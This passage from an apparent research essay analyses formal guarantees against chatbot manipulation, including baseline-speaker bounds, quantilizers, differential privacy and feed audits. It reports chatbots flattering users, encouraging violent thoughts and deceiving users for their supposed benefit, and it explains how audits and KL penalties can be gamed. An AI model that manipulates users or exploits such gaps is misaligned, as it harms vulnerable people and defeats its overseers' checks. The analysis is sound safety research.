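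| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Claude conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Vanderbilt records, 2026 | Mental-health patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 0.013% |

The first three rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Platformer applied them to the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time, and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that its detection includes false positives. The first two rates don't measure harm caused by the chatbot, since people who are already ill use ChatGPT too. The yearly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania could be from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they are always different people.

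The Claude figures are closer to measuring influence. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief included statements such as "you've opened my eyes" and actions based on the belief. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. Sharma and colleagues think the rate is probably a lower bound, because people can act on a false belief without returning to mention it. They also found that conversations with more vulnerable users were riskier, but this is only a correlation, and people in crisis may bring up riskier subjects.

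Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. Researchers classified 28 of them as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. In 64% of these cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely set off new ones. According to the study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers searched health records for words such as "ChatGPT". They would therefore have missed patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots or never wrote down the answer.

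Other clinical evidence suggests that severe cases occur but are rare. The psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients with "AI psychosis" but it never came. An analysis of psychiatric records in Denmark, described by PsyPost, found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or aggravated eating disorders.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) read the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the model was known, most were with GPT-4o. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average for more than twice as long as they otherwise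 would have. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots sometimes encouraged those thoughts, although the paper gives the rate as 17% in one place and 33% in another.

These 19 people volunteered because they had been harmed, so their logs can't be used to estimate how often such harm happens. But the logs do show that real people go through delusional spirals like those Chandra and colleagues simulated.

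### A second guarantee

An engineer could narrow the gap by adding a stricter guarantee for vulnerable people. European consumer law already has two tiers. Courts usually ask how the average consumer would react to a practice. Under Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, they instead consider the average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity.

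This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot for two reasons. First, a lender may honestly not have foreseen that its chatbot would learn to single out gullible borrowers, although that excuse is weaker now that researchers have published the mechanism. Second, a model may recognise gullible people by patterns in their writing that no human could name, so the group may not be "clearly identifiable" to a court. The FTC's rule about targeted audiences raises a similar problem, because a chatbot may target a group that nobody at the company chose. And a test based on a group's average member still leaves out its most credulous members.

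Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has similar conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm to the ban on manipulative techniques, but doesn't require any particular technique. It doesn't list credulity, and the Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness by itself because anybody may experience it. This ban therefore doesn't cover a healthy, solvent adult who believes whatever a chatbot tells her, though the ban on manipulative techniques may.

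One kind of two-tier guarantee doesn't require anyone to identify vulnerable people. Let $H^+$ be a larger class that contains $H$ and also includes credulous listeners, and let $B^+$ be the gravest of the bad outcomes in $B$. The engineer then requires

$$\Pr[\text{outcome} \in B] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } h \in H, \qquad \Pr[\text{outcome} \in B^+] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } h \in H^+.$$

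The guarantee protects roughly rational borrowers from every loan they would be better off without, but it protects credulous borrowers only from loans that would make them lose their homes. This follows the idea behind the ruling on Kirchner's swimmers, that rarer reactions should count when the harm is worse. The chatbot has to be more careful with everyone, but only when the stakes are high. The engineer still has to keep constructed listeners out of $H^+$, because otherwise the second requirement would forbid everything. The guarantee also still doesn't cover lesser harms to credulous people.

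### Waiting for signs of vulnerability

Another approach is to impose a stricter duty once the chatbot has evidence that a user is vulnerable. English negligence law has a precedent in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951). A garage worker who was blind in one eye lost the sight of the other when a metal chip flew into it. His employer didn't normally give goggles to people doing that job, but the House of Lords held that it owed him more care than it owed his colleagues because it knew about his blind eye.

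Such a duty depends on detecting vulnerable users, who are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At OpenAI's rate, a million weekly users include 700 people with such signs. The detector flags 630 of them along with 9,993 other users, so about 94% of its alarms are false. If false alarms occur at random each week, an ordinary user has a 41% chance of at least one in a year. This many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the chatbot stop flattering people, but not if it locks their accounts or alerts a relative.

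The detector also misses people who have shown no signs yet. In the Vanderbilt study, 61% of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, so a search for an earlier diagnosis of psychosis would often have found nothing. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe, while using a chatbot, that she was communicating with the dead.

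Detecting exploitation instead of vulnerability has a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise replies that used a customer's situation as leverage. When open models wrote the replies, the programs missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative ones sent to vulnerable customers, depending on the vulnerability, but only 8% to 16% of those sent to the matched customers. The researchers suggest this is because sympathetic replies also mention the customer's troubles, which makes exploitative replies harder to distinguish from them.

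Newer models respond better to visible distress. On OpenAI's own test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, an October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable replies from 27% to 92%. But the clinicians who judged replies for the company agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is uncertain. OpenAI has also said that its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies from all three versions of ChatGPT tested. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use, which matters because people at risk of psychosis may be poorer than average.

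Age is easier to define than credulity. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether a user was under 18, treat doubtful cases as minors and let adults prove their age. This helps children, although it means asking some adults for identification. But age is a poor guide to who will spiral into delusion. Only four of the 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues gave demographic details, and those four were between 30 and 55.

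### Taking the victim as one finds him

In tort law, a wrongdoer must take the victim as he finds him, so fragile people receive full compensation without anyone having to identify them first. In the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), an employer's negligence let molten metal burn a worker's lip. The burn triggered a cancer to which he was predisposed, and he died. The employer was liable for his death, even though most people would have suffered only a burn.

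Applied to chatbots, the rule would make the developer pay for a credulous victim's whole loss, giving it a financial reason to care about people outside $H$. But the rule only determines how much a wrongdoer owes, so the victim must first show that the developer did something wrong. Courts often judge that by what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and a borrower who takes a fair sentence as a promise would probably be unable to show it.

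Lawsuits also depend on people knowing that they have a complaint. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it. Such people see no reason to sue, so liability would deter the most effective manipulation least.

### Privacy, paternalism and blandness

A chatbot that knows more about its users can protect them better. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators scored replies to health and financial questions on a seven-point safety scale. Replies that looked safe when evaluators had no information about the user scored 5, but the score fell to 3 when evaluators considered them as advice to a highly vulnerable person. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) tested questions from people with eating disorders and found that the model gave high-risk replies about twice as often when it was given only the question as when it was also given a short biography. Some replies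 were still high-risk even with the biography.

The same information can help a chatbot exploit people, as the airline customer's case shows. Thieves and advertisers would also want a company's file on who is lonely, indebted or manic. This is a good reason to prefer the guarantee based on grave outcomes, which needs no file, and to limit detection to what a user has revealed in the conversation. The developer could go further and make the chatbot's replies independent of users' traits. That would prevent targeting, but the chatbot would also treat a person in crisis like anybody else.

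Paternalism is a serious worry if a stricter guarantee means withholding information. An anxious borrower who asks how many people fall behind on their loans is entitled to the answer, even if it upsets her. Telling a chatbot to protect fragile users may also give it one more justification for manipulating them. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit.

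But the objection has little force against a ban on the behaviour these studies recorded. A gullible person loses no freedom when a chatbot is barred from encouraging her to take drugs or using her poverty to sell her a voucher, because the ban restricts the chatbot and she can still decide for herself.

Blandness is also a drawback. Nie and colleagues treated preachy replies and needless refusals as defects when developing Meta's chatbots. Across the 15 versions, the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%, and needless refusals in real users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. A company that applied the strictest standard to everyone would probably bring back some of these defects and lose users to less strict competitors.

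Taking extra care only when there are signs of risk seems to avoid much of this drawback. OpenAI gave ChatGPT short safety summaries to help it recognise dangers that become clear only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. So far the method covers only self-harm and harm to others, where signs of danger are easier to recognise than credulity.

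## Guarantees relative to a baseline speaker

A weaker guarantee can cover credulous people, and even constructed listeners. It is that the system is hardly more likely to harm anyone than some other speaker, the *baseline speaker*, would be in its place. Database privacy researchers settled for a similar guarantee in 2006, after one of them proved that the stronger one they had wanted was impossible.

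### Terry Gross's height

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without access to it. Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet this standard.

Her example treats a person's exact height as sensitive. A database releases the average height of women of each nationality, and an attacker already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He can infer little from that alone, but with the released average he can work out her height, even if she isn't in the database.

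The general proof assumes there is someone who knows the data and can therefore predict what the database will release. This person picks a secret, encrypts it using the predicted answers as the key, and gives the result to the attacker, who can't decrypt it until the database releases those answers. This works for any database whose answers are hard to guess in advance, and a database with predictable answers would be useless. Making the answers slightly less precise doesn't prevent it.

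Encryption avoids this problem because the recipient of a message has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. As Dwork points out, a database can't separate users from attackers this way, because the attacker is also one of the users it is meant to inform. A chatbot has the same problem, since the same reply can inform one listener and provoke a harmful reaction in another.

| | Private databases | Manipulation |
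|---|---|---|
| Absolute promise | Nobody learns anything new about an individual | No listener comes to harm |
| What defeats it | An attacker with a suitable clue | A listener with a suitable reaction |
| Does releasing nothing help? | Yes | No, because some listener reacts badly to silence |
| Relative promise | The risk is almost the same with or without one person's data | The risk is almost the same as with the baseline speaker |

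The two results differ in how realistic their counterexamples are. A database designer has to take the attacker seriously, because somebody could easily know how Gross compares with the average Lithuanian. The constructed listener takes out a loan because a train leaves at 9:14, which nobody does, so an engineer can dismiss that listener as unreal.

Dwork's replacement, *differential privacy*, compares what a database releases with what it would have released without one person's data. For any two datasets that differ in one person's entry, and any set of possible outputs, the probability of an output in that set may differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A later version adds a small allowance, $\delta$. (This $\varepsilon$ measures closeness. It isn't the tolerated probability of failure that the same letter stood for in the earlier guarantees.)

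The standard method is to add random noise. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise with a typical size of 10 is enough for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and noise of that size hardly matters in a count of a million. Someone may still learn Gross's height, but not because she agreed to take part.

*Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for relative guarantees. It treats a data release as a game between a sender and a receiver, much like the one between the prosecutor and the judge, and measures how much the release improves the receiver's guess. If the receiver already knew everything, an absolute measure would give every method of release the same bad score. In the same way, a man who takes out a loan whatever anyone tells him makes every chatbot look equally harmful under an absolute guarantee. A relative guarantee doesn't count his loan against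 the chatbot, because he would also have taken it out after talking to the baseline speaker.

### A guarantee for every listener

Write $\pi$ for the system's policy and $\beta$ for the baseline speaker's. The relative guarantee requires that for every human model $h$ and every set $A$ of reactions,

$$\Pr_{\pi,h}[\text{reaction} \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr_{\beta,h}[\text{reaction} \in A] + \delta.$$

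To prove this for a single reply, an engineer only has to compare the two speakers and check that $\pi(S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\beta(S) + \delta$ for every set $S$ of replies.

The proof is short. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that a given listener reacts in the way we care about, such as by taking the loan, after reply $x$. If $\delta$ is zero, then $\pi(x) \le e^{\varepsilon}\beta(x)$ for every reply, so

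$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\sum_x \beta(x)\,r(x).$$

The left side is the chance that she takes the loan after hearing from the system, and the sum on the right is her chance with the baseline speaker. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some replies may exceed the limit, but by at most $\delta$ in total. Since $r(x)$ is never above 1, this adds at most $\delta$ to her risk.

The proof places no restrictions on $r$. The guarantee holds even if the listener is credulous, suspicious, impaired or designed to be the worst case, because the speaker affects her reaction only through the words she reads. Privacy researchers rely on the same property when they let people use a private release however they like.

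Constructed listeners are still a problem for relative guarantees. If the system uses some set of replies more often than the limit allows, we can define a listener who takes the loan after exactly those replies, and the guarantee fails for her. So a relative guarantee holds for every conceivable human only if the system stays close to the baseline speaker in everything it writes. The system can always do this by copying the baseline exactly, but the guarantee leaves little room to do anything else.

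The guarantee can also hold when a listener is very likely to come to harm. If the baseline speaker is equally likely to give each of four replies, the man who is safe only after the reply "9:14" takes the loan 75% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee allows a system to raise that to 83%.

### What happens over a hundred replies

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If the baseline speaker's reply leads a listener into a bad loan 1 time in 1,000, the system's reply does so at most about 1.105 times in 1,000, which is a strong guarantee.

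The guarantee weakens quickly over a conversation. The probability of a complete transcript is the product of the probabilities of the speaker's replies and the listener's messages. The listener follows the same rule whichever speaker she is talking to, so her factors cancel when we take the ratio of the transcript's probabilities under the two speakers. Each reply contributes a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so after $n$ replies the limit on the ratio is $e^{n\varepsilon}$.

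| Replies | Largest factor | Bound if the baseline's risk over the whole conversation is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 100 | 22,026 | None, since it exceeds 100% |

Differential privacy has the same weakness when several people worry about what their combined data reveal. For $c$ people the factor is $e^{c\varepsilon}$, which Dwork thinks may be tolerable for small $c$. Bon and colleagues note that organisations often use values of $\varepsilon$ so large that the guarantee may be vacuous.

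The engineer can recover some of the guarantee by also preventing the system from being much less likely than the baseline to give any reply. Probabilities add up to 1, so the system can favour some replies only by making others less likely. If we measure departures by the logarithm of the ratio of the system's probability to the baseline's, each reply can contribute up to 0.1, but the average contribution is at most 0.005. Over a hundred replies, a standard inequality for sums of bounded random steps then shows that the system produces transcripts with a ratio above 34 at most 1% of the time. The bound for the whole conversation becomes about 4.4%, which is 44 times the baseline's risk but still informative.

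She could also set one limit for the whole conversation and divide it among the replies. To keep the factor at 1.105 over a hundred replies, she would give each reply an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, which would make the system almost indistinguishable from the baseline.

The length of a reply causes a similar problem. If a chatbot writes a 200-word reply in which it is 5% more likely than the baseline to choose each word, the ratio for the whole reply is about 17,000. A chatbot can therefore fail the comparison because of its style, even if it gives the same advice as the baseline. The engineer could compare only the advice, for instance by sorting replies into "take it", "don't take it" and "get another quote". But this would restrict the listener class again, because the proof would cover only listeners who react to the advice and never to how the chatbot phrases it.

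### Picking the best of a trusted speaker's replies

A system can do better than its baseline and still keep a bound on harm. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The designer chooses a set of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. The system ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

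A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes each action at most ten times as often as the source does. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ causes. Then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \beta(a)\,c(a),$$

so the expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or how to measure it, as long as it is never negative. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better at the system's goal.

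Suppose 1% of a careful human adviser's replies are misleading, and a quantilizer ranks possible replies by how many thumbs-up they would get. If users like the misleading replies best, all of them fall in the top tenth, and with $q = 0.1$ the quantilizer misleads people 10% of the time. With $q = 0.01$, it misleads them every time. So the bound is exact in bad cases, and the danger grows as the system becomes more selective.

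A developer can easily approximate this by drawing ten replies from the baseline and sending the one the system rates highest. Any given reply is then sent at most ten times as often as the baseline would send it, because it first has to appear among the ten draws. The test of a preference model on Claude replies used this method with up to 32 candidates, so it could in principle have multiplied the harm by 32, but the rate hardly changed.

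A developer can also enforce a limit while the chatbot is running, if she can compute how likely the chatbot and the baseline each are to write a given reply. When the chatbot drafts a reply that it is more than nine times as likely to write as the baseline is, she replaces the draft with a reply from the baseline. Users then receive no reply more than ten times as often as the baseline would send it.

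*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. If one in every hundred of the adviser's replies saves somebody £100,000 and another loses somebody £100,000, her advice does no hidden harm on average. But if the chatbot's top ten replies include the harmful one and not the beneficial one, its expected loss is £10,000 per conversation. Ten times the adviser's average harm is still zero, so a guarantee based on that multiple does not protect against this loss.

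Carey proved that the quantilizer gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms are limited, only imitating the baseline is safe. He also showed that a system that maximises a weighted mix of its own goal and resemblance to the baseline may always choose the same action, and that the hidden harm of that action has no upper limit.

He then tested quantilizers on three simulated games in which the stated score didn't quite match what the designer wanted. In all three, a program trained purely to maximise the score exploited it, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game, where a simulated figure has to hop forwards. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game for which the theory gave any guarantee.

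Quantilizers are difficult to use in conversations because, as MIRI reports, they behave poorly in repeated games. If a system picks from the top tenth of its options at each of ten turns, the guarantee limits expected harm only to ten to the tenth power times the baseline speaker's. To avoid this, the system has to choose one plan for the whole conversation at the start, which makes it hard to respond to what the listener says.

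### Near access-freeness and the patient user

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a similar guarantee for copyright, which is meant to stop a model trained on a poem from reproducing it. The paper compares the model with a "safe" one trained without that poem. A model is *near access-free* if, for every copyrighted work, it is at most $2^k$ times as likely to produce any given output as the safe model for that work. Here $k$ is measured in bits, so a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ corresponds to about 0.14 bits.

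This guarantee can allow a large departure from the safe model because that model is so unlikely to produce the poem by accident. Suppose the probability is $2^{-500}$. Allowing 20 bits of departure raises it to $2^{-480}$, which is still negligible. But a baseline speaker misleads people far more often than that. If its rate is 1 in 1,000, allowing ten bits raises the bound above 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

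Their method for building such a model may suit advice better than the numbers do. They split the training data so that no copyrighted work is in both halves, train a model on each half and combine the two. One way to combine them is to give every output a probability in proportion to the *smaller* of the two models' probabilities. Here is how that would work with chatbots from two rival lenders:

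| Reply | Lender A's chatbot | Lender B's chatbot | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take A's loan" | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| "Take B's loan" | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| "Compare some quotes" | 40% | 40% | 100% |

The combined chatbot is at most 2.5 times as likely to give any particular reply as either lender's chatbot, so each listener's risk is at most 2.5 times what it would be with whichever of the two is less dangerous for them. The combined chatbot drops any bias that only one lender has but keeps any they share, such as a preference for people to borrow rather than not.

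In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026) proved that near access-freeness doesn't prevent verbatim copying, because its limit applies to each prompt separately and a user may send many. His proof uses a model that is always within $k$ bits of pure noise but lets a user who sends enough prompts reconstruct the entire training set.

Suppose a safe model answers every yes-or-no question with a fair coin toss, and a second model gives the true answer 55% of the time. The second model is then never more than 1.105 times as likely as the safe one to give any particular answer. One answer from the second model tells you almost nothing, but if you ask it the same question 500 times and take the majority answer, you will be right about 99% of the time.

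A borrower who consults a chatbot every week is like that patient user, except that she isn't trying to extract anything. If the chatbot slightly favours one lender in each reply, no single conversation looks unusual, but the effects on her add up. A relative guarantee therefore has to limit the total deviation from the baseline over her whole history with the system, and the calculation above shows how small each step must then be.

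Cohen's fix is to protect only "blameless" users. A user is blameless if she would hardly ever copy a work in a clean room, where she uses a model that never had access to that work. Such a user should also hardly ever copy it with the real model. Cohen proved that differentially private training achieves this when each copyrighted work influences at most one item in the training data. Her risk of copying is then at most roughly $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the number of copyrighted works times her risk in the clean room. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and 200,000 works, the limit is about 30 million times her clean-room risk, and Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical.

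Blame also matters when someone asks a chatbot for the most persuasive case for taking out a loan. As when a user pastes in a poem and asks a model to print it, the baseline would comply too, so the system hasn't added anything. Vyas and colleagues consider this outcome reasonable, and it seems reasonable for persuasion too, at least when the person understands what she has asked for.

### Auditing a feed

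Copyright and privacy guarantees need a developer's cooperation. By contrast, in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2021) designed a test that an outside auditor can run on a platform without seeing its code or its users. The auditor invents two users who differ in one respect, such as their politics. The auditor then asks the platform for a feed for each and checks whether the feeds differ by more than chance would explain.

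The auditor treats each feed as a sample from an unknown mixture of content, estimates each mixture, and compares the estimates, adjusting for their precision. Suppose a lender's site shows 50 reviews to each of two invented customers, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If one customer sees 25 favourable reviews, the site fails if the other sees 35 or more. With a thousand reviews each, the site fails if the gap exceeds about four percentage points.

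Cen and Shah prove that this test protects people's decisions even though the auditor never observes any. The platform's inputs affect a user's decisions only through the feed, so nobody can detect a difference from the decisions that they couldn't detect from the feed. Cen and Shah also describe the "most gullible user", whose decisions follow the feed most closely. She estimates the mixture behind it without bias and with the smallest possible random error. Other users either let something besides the feed influence them, like a man who stays in favour of vaccines whatever he reads, or trust the feed less. Cen and Shah reason that if her beliefs are indistinguishable after two different feeds, everyone else's will be too.

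The name "worst-case human" is misleading, because she is a perfect statistician. A man who gives every post twice the weight it deserves will change his beliefs more than she does. The audit limits only how much his decisions can differ between the two feeds. With 50 reviews, the probability that he makes a given decision can differ by at most 18 percentage points.

The result about her also needs strong assumptions:

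- The platform draws every item independently from the same mixture.
- The mixture belongs to a well-behaved mathematical family, the "exponential" family, which includes the normal distribution.
- The value she places on each option rises or falls in a straight line with what she believes.

The proof that the test keeps false alarms at the guaranteed rate also requires a very long feed. A chatbot breaks the first assumption, since each of its replies depends on the previous ones. And one ruinous sentence among a thousand harmless ones would hardly change the estimated mixture.

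The audit can also reward a questionable strategy. Cen and Shah show that a platform can often pass without losing anything by making feeds more varied, because variety makes the mixture harder to estimate. They welcome this, since a conservative reader would then see some left-leaning articles on Covid and a liberal reader some right-leaning ones. But in their simplified example, the platform keeps the feed's average slant the same and only increases the spread. So a lender could pass the audit and still show anxious customers rosier reviews on average, provided it mixed in enough very good and very bad ones.

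Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object to designing audits around the most gullible user. Because this user comes from a model, she may be more gullible than any real person, in which case the auditor raises too many false alarms. They also think the approach would stop everybody from changing their opinions gradually and naturally, since even a slight change in her opinions counts as a violation. They instead average the platform's influence over a set of users, and they follow feeds over time so that a platform can't pass by behaving well only on the day of the test. Averaging is more realistic, but it loses the protection for susceptible people that the worst case was supposed to provide.

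### Treating everyone alike

Cen and Shah's test checks whether a system is insensitive to a trait, which is different from checking whether it is close to a baseline. A chatbot that tells every borrower "you'll have no trouble with this loan" is perfectly insensitive, but it would fail a comparison with an honest adviser. An honest adviser may speak differently to someone recently widowed, and a chatbot that closely copied him would pass the comparison but fail a test of insensitivity to bereavement.

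Differential privacy itself is a kind of insensitivity, since it limits how much one person's data can change the output.

If the baseline ignores the trait and the chatbot is within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of it in both directions, then the chatbot's replies to any two users who differ only in that trait are within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chatbot can be at most 22% more likely to flatter a gullible borrower than a sceptical one.

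A later paper, *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023), combines the audit with a baseline. The auditor compares a user's feed with what the user would have seen without the platform's selection, such as posts in chronological order or a random draw from the accounts they follow. The platform passes if the auditor can't tell which feed is which. Cen et al. chose this standard partly because American law makes it very difficult for a government to define acceptable content, and a baseline that users create through their own choices avoids the need for such a definition.

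### Choosing the baseline

Choosing silence as the baseline brings back the original problem, even though it seems the most cautious choice. A silent baseline writes any message with probability zero, and $e^{\varepsilon}$ times zero is still zero, so the system may write something with probability at most $\delta$. This is about as restrictive as Tarsney's standard became when it had to cover every listener.

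A chronological feed is a natural baseline for social media because it already exists and nobody designed it to persuade a particular reader. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be an unselected sample of the evidence. If a lender has three good reviews and seven bad ones, a baseline that picks three reviews at random shows only the good ones 1 time in 120. A chatbot that always shows only the good ones does so 120 times as often as the baseline, so it would violate even a loose limit on that ratio. But unselected evidence often answers a question poorly, and people use chatbots largely because they want the evidence selected for them.

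Most people would probably prefer an expert on loans who earns nothing from them. The engineer can't employ one to answer every question, and she needs to know how likely he is to give each possible reply, including replies he has never given. In practice she would train a model to predict him. Developers already do something similar. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leading language models of the time were all trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from a model that merely predicts text.

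That penalty usually limits the *average* departure, known as the KL divergence, which can be small even when a rare departure is disastrous. Suppose a chatbot copies the expert in 99% of conversations and in the other 1% sends a manipulative message that he sends once in a million. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, but it sends the message 10,000 times as often as he does. To use KL divergence in their copyright bound, Vyas and colleagues had to assume that departures are seldom much larger than average, and add a $\delta$ for the exceptions.

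Cohen and colleagues also proved that when the baseline is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy, such as an expert's, staying close to it no longer reliably controls an advanced system. They found some supporting evidence when they trained a language model this way. For example, suppose the expert would never invent a deadline, but the predictor can't be certain of that and gives an invented deadline a probability of 1 in 1,000. The system may then invent deadlines while the relative guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", though so far only as a theoretical alternative.

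One could also compare how a person's opinions change after using the system with how they would have changed without it. This fits the ordinary idea of manipulation well, because people change their minds anyway, and it answers Huleihel and Refael's complaint about freezing everyone's views. Experimenters estimate the change that would have happened anyway by giving a control group a conversation on an unrelated topic. But this baseline describes listeners instead of a speaker, and the engineer can learn it only for groups. She loses the proof that covered every listener without modelling any of them.

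### What the baseline doesn't know

Suppose a lender doubled its late fees this morning. The chatbot has read the new terms but the expert hasn't, so the expert would mention doubled fees in perhaps 1 conversation in 1,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chatbot may warn borrowers in at most 1.105 conversations in 1,000.

To let it warn 90% of them, the engineer would have to raise the factor to 900. She would then also let it commit, 90% of the time, any swindle that the expert commits 1 time in 1,000. The guarantee compares only probabilities, so it can't distinguish a true warning from a swindle if the baseline is equally unlikely to produce either. Dwork faced the same tension, because a release is useful to the extent that nobody could have predicted it, and the attacker's clue exploits that unpredictability.

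Giving the expert the same documents solves the easy cases. An expert who has read this morning's terms will mention the fees, and one with a timetable will answer "9:14". Sharing documents doesn't help when the system finds something in them that the expert would miss, and finding such things is the main reason to use a very capable system. Exempting true statements from the comparison doesn't work either, because a chatbot that can choose which true statements to make can go back to showing only the three good reviews.

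A guarantee relative to a baseline speaker suits systems meant to do what a good human adviser does, but more cheaply and at any hour. The more a system knows beyond what the baseline speaker knows, the more the guarantee disadvantages the people the system advises.

### When the baseline does harm

A relative guarantee carries over any flaws in the baseline. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that if a user follows accounts that spread conspiracy theories, a feed close to her baseline will contain them too. They recommend combining their audit with other rules. A lender could deliberately do much worse by choosing its own sales staff as the baseline, because its chatbot could then manipulate customers as often as the staff do and still meet the guarantee.

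Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen cites, raise a legal version of this objection to near access-freeness. They point out that someone who copies a work can't defend himself by showing that he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Similarly, a borrower deceived by a chatbot could fairly reply that it doesn't matter to her whether a salesman would have deceived her too.

The guarantee also protects the most fragile people least. It covers everyone, so in one sense it has no protection gap, but the risk it allows to be added grows with the baseline risk. If the baseline misleads a listener 1 time in 1,000, a factor of 1.105 adds about 1 in 10,000. If it misleads a credulous listener 30% of the time, the same factor adds 3 percentage points, and the guarantee does not reduce the original 30%.

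Scale matters too. A human adviser who misleads 1 client in 1,000 may harm a handful of people over a career. At the same rate, a chatbot with a billion users would mislead a million of them, probably in the same direction.

The engineer can deal with some of this by testing the baseline on people first. If 30,000 people talk to the baseline speaker and none is harmed, the rule of 3 puts its average risk below 1 in 10,000. Because the relative guarantee holds for each listener, it also holds for the average. A chatbot whose conversations stay within a factor of 2.7 of the baseline therefore has an average risk below 2.7 in 10,000, without being tested on another 30,000 people. The same trial covers every later version of the chatbot that stays within that factor, as long as its users resemble the people in the trial.

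## Judging by what the system aims at instead of what it causes

Comparison with a baseline speaker can't distinguish a true warning about late fees from a swindle if the baseline would hardly ever write either. Most people would distinguish them by whether the chatbot is trying to inform the borrower or to get her signature. An intent-based criterion uses that difference as the test. It also seems to spare the engineer from modelling people, because the reaction of the man who takes out a loan on reading "9:14" is no evidence of what the chatbot was trying to do.

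### A test for aims

To guarantee that a system isn't trying to do something, we need a precise definition of "trying". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, if Alice's plants were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother watering them, so she intends her watering to make them grow.

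Suppose the man takes out his loan after the chatbot answers "9:14". Even if he were guaranteed to take out the loan without an answer, the chatbot would still do better by answering, because otherwise he wouldn't know when his train leaves. So the loan was not its aim. But if he were guaranteed to learn the departure time without an answer, answering would have no advantage, so the chatbot's aim was to tell him the time.

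The formal version uses a causal model, which describes what influences what and with what probability. Let $U$ be the agent's *utility*, a score for how good the result is for the agent, and let $\hat\pi$ be a policy it could have followed instead of $\pi$. The agent intends the outcomes $Y$ if

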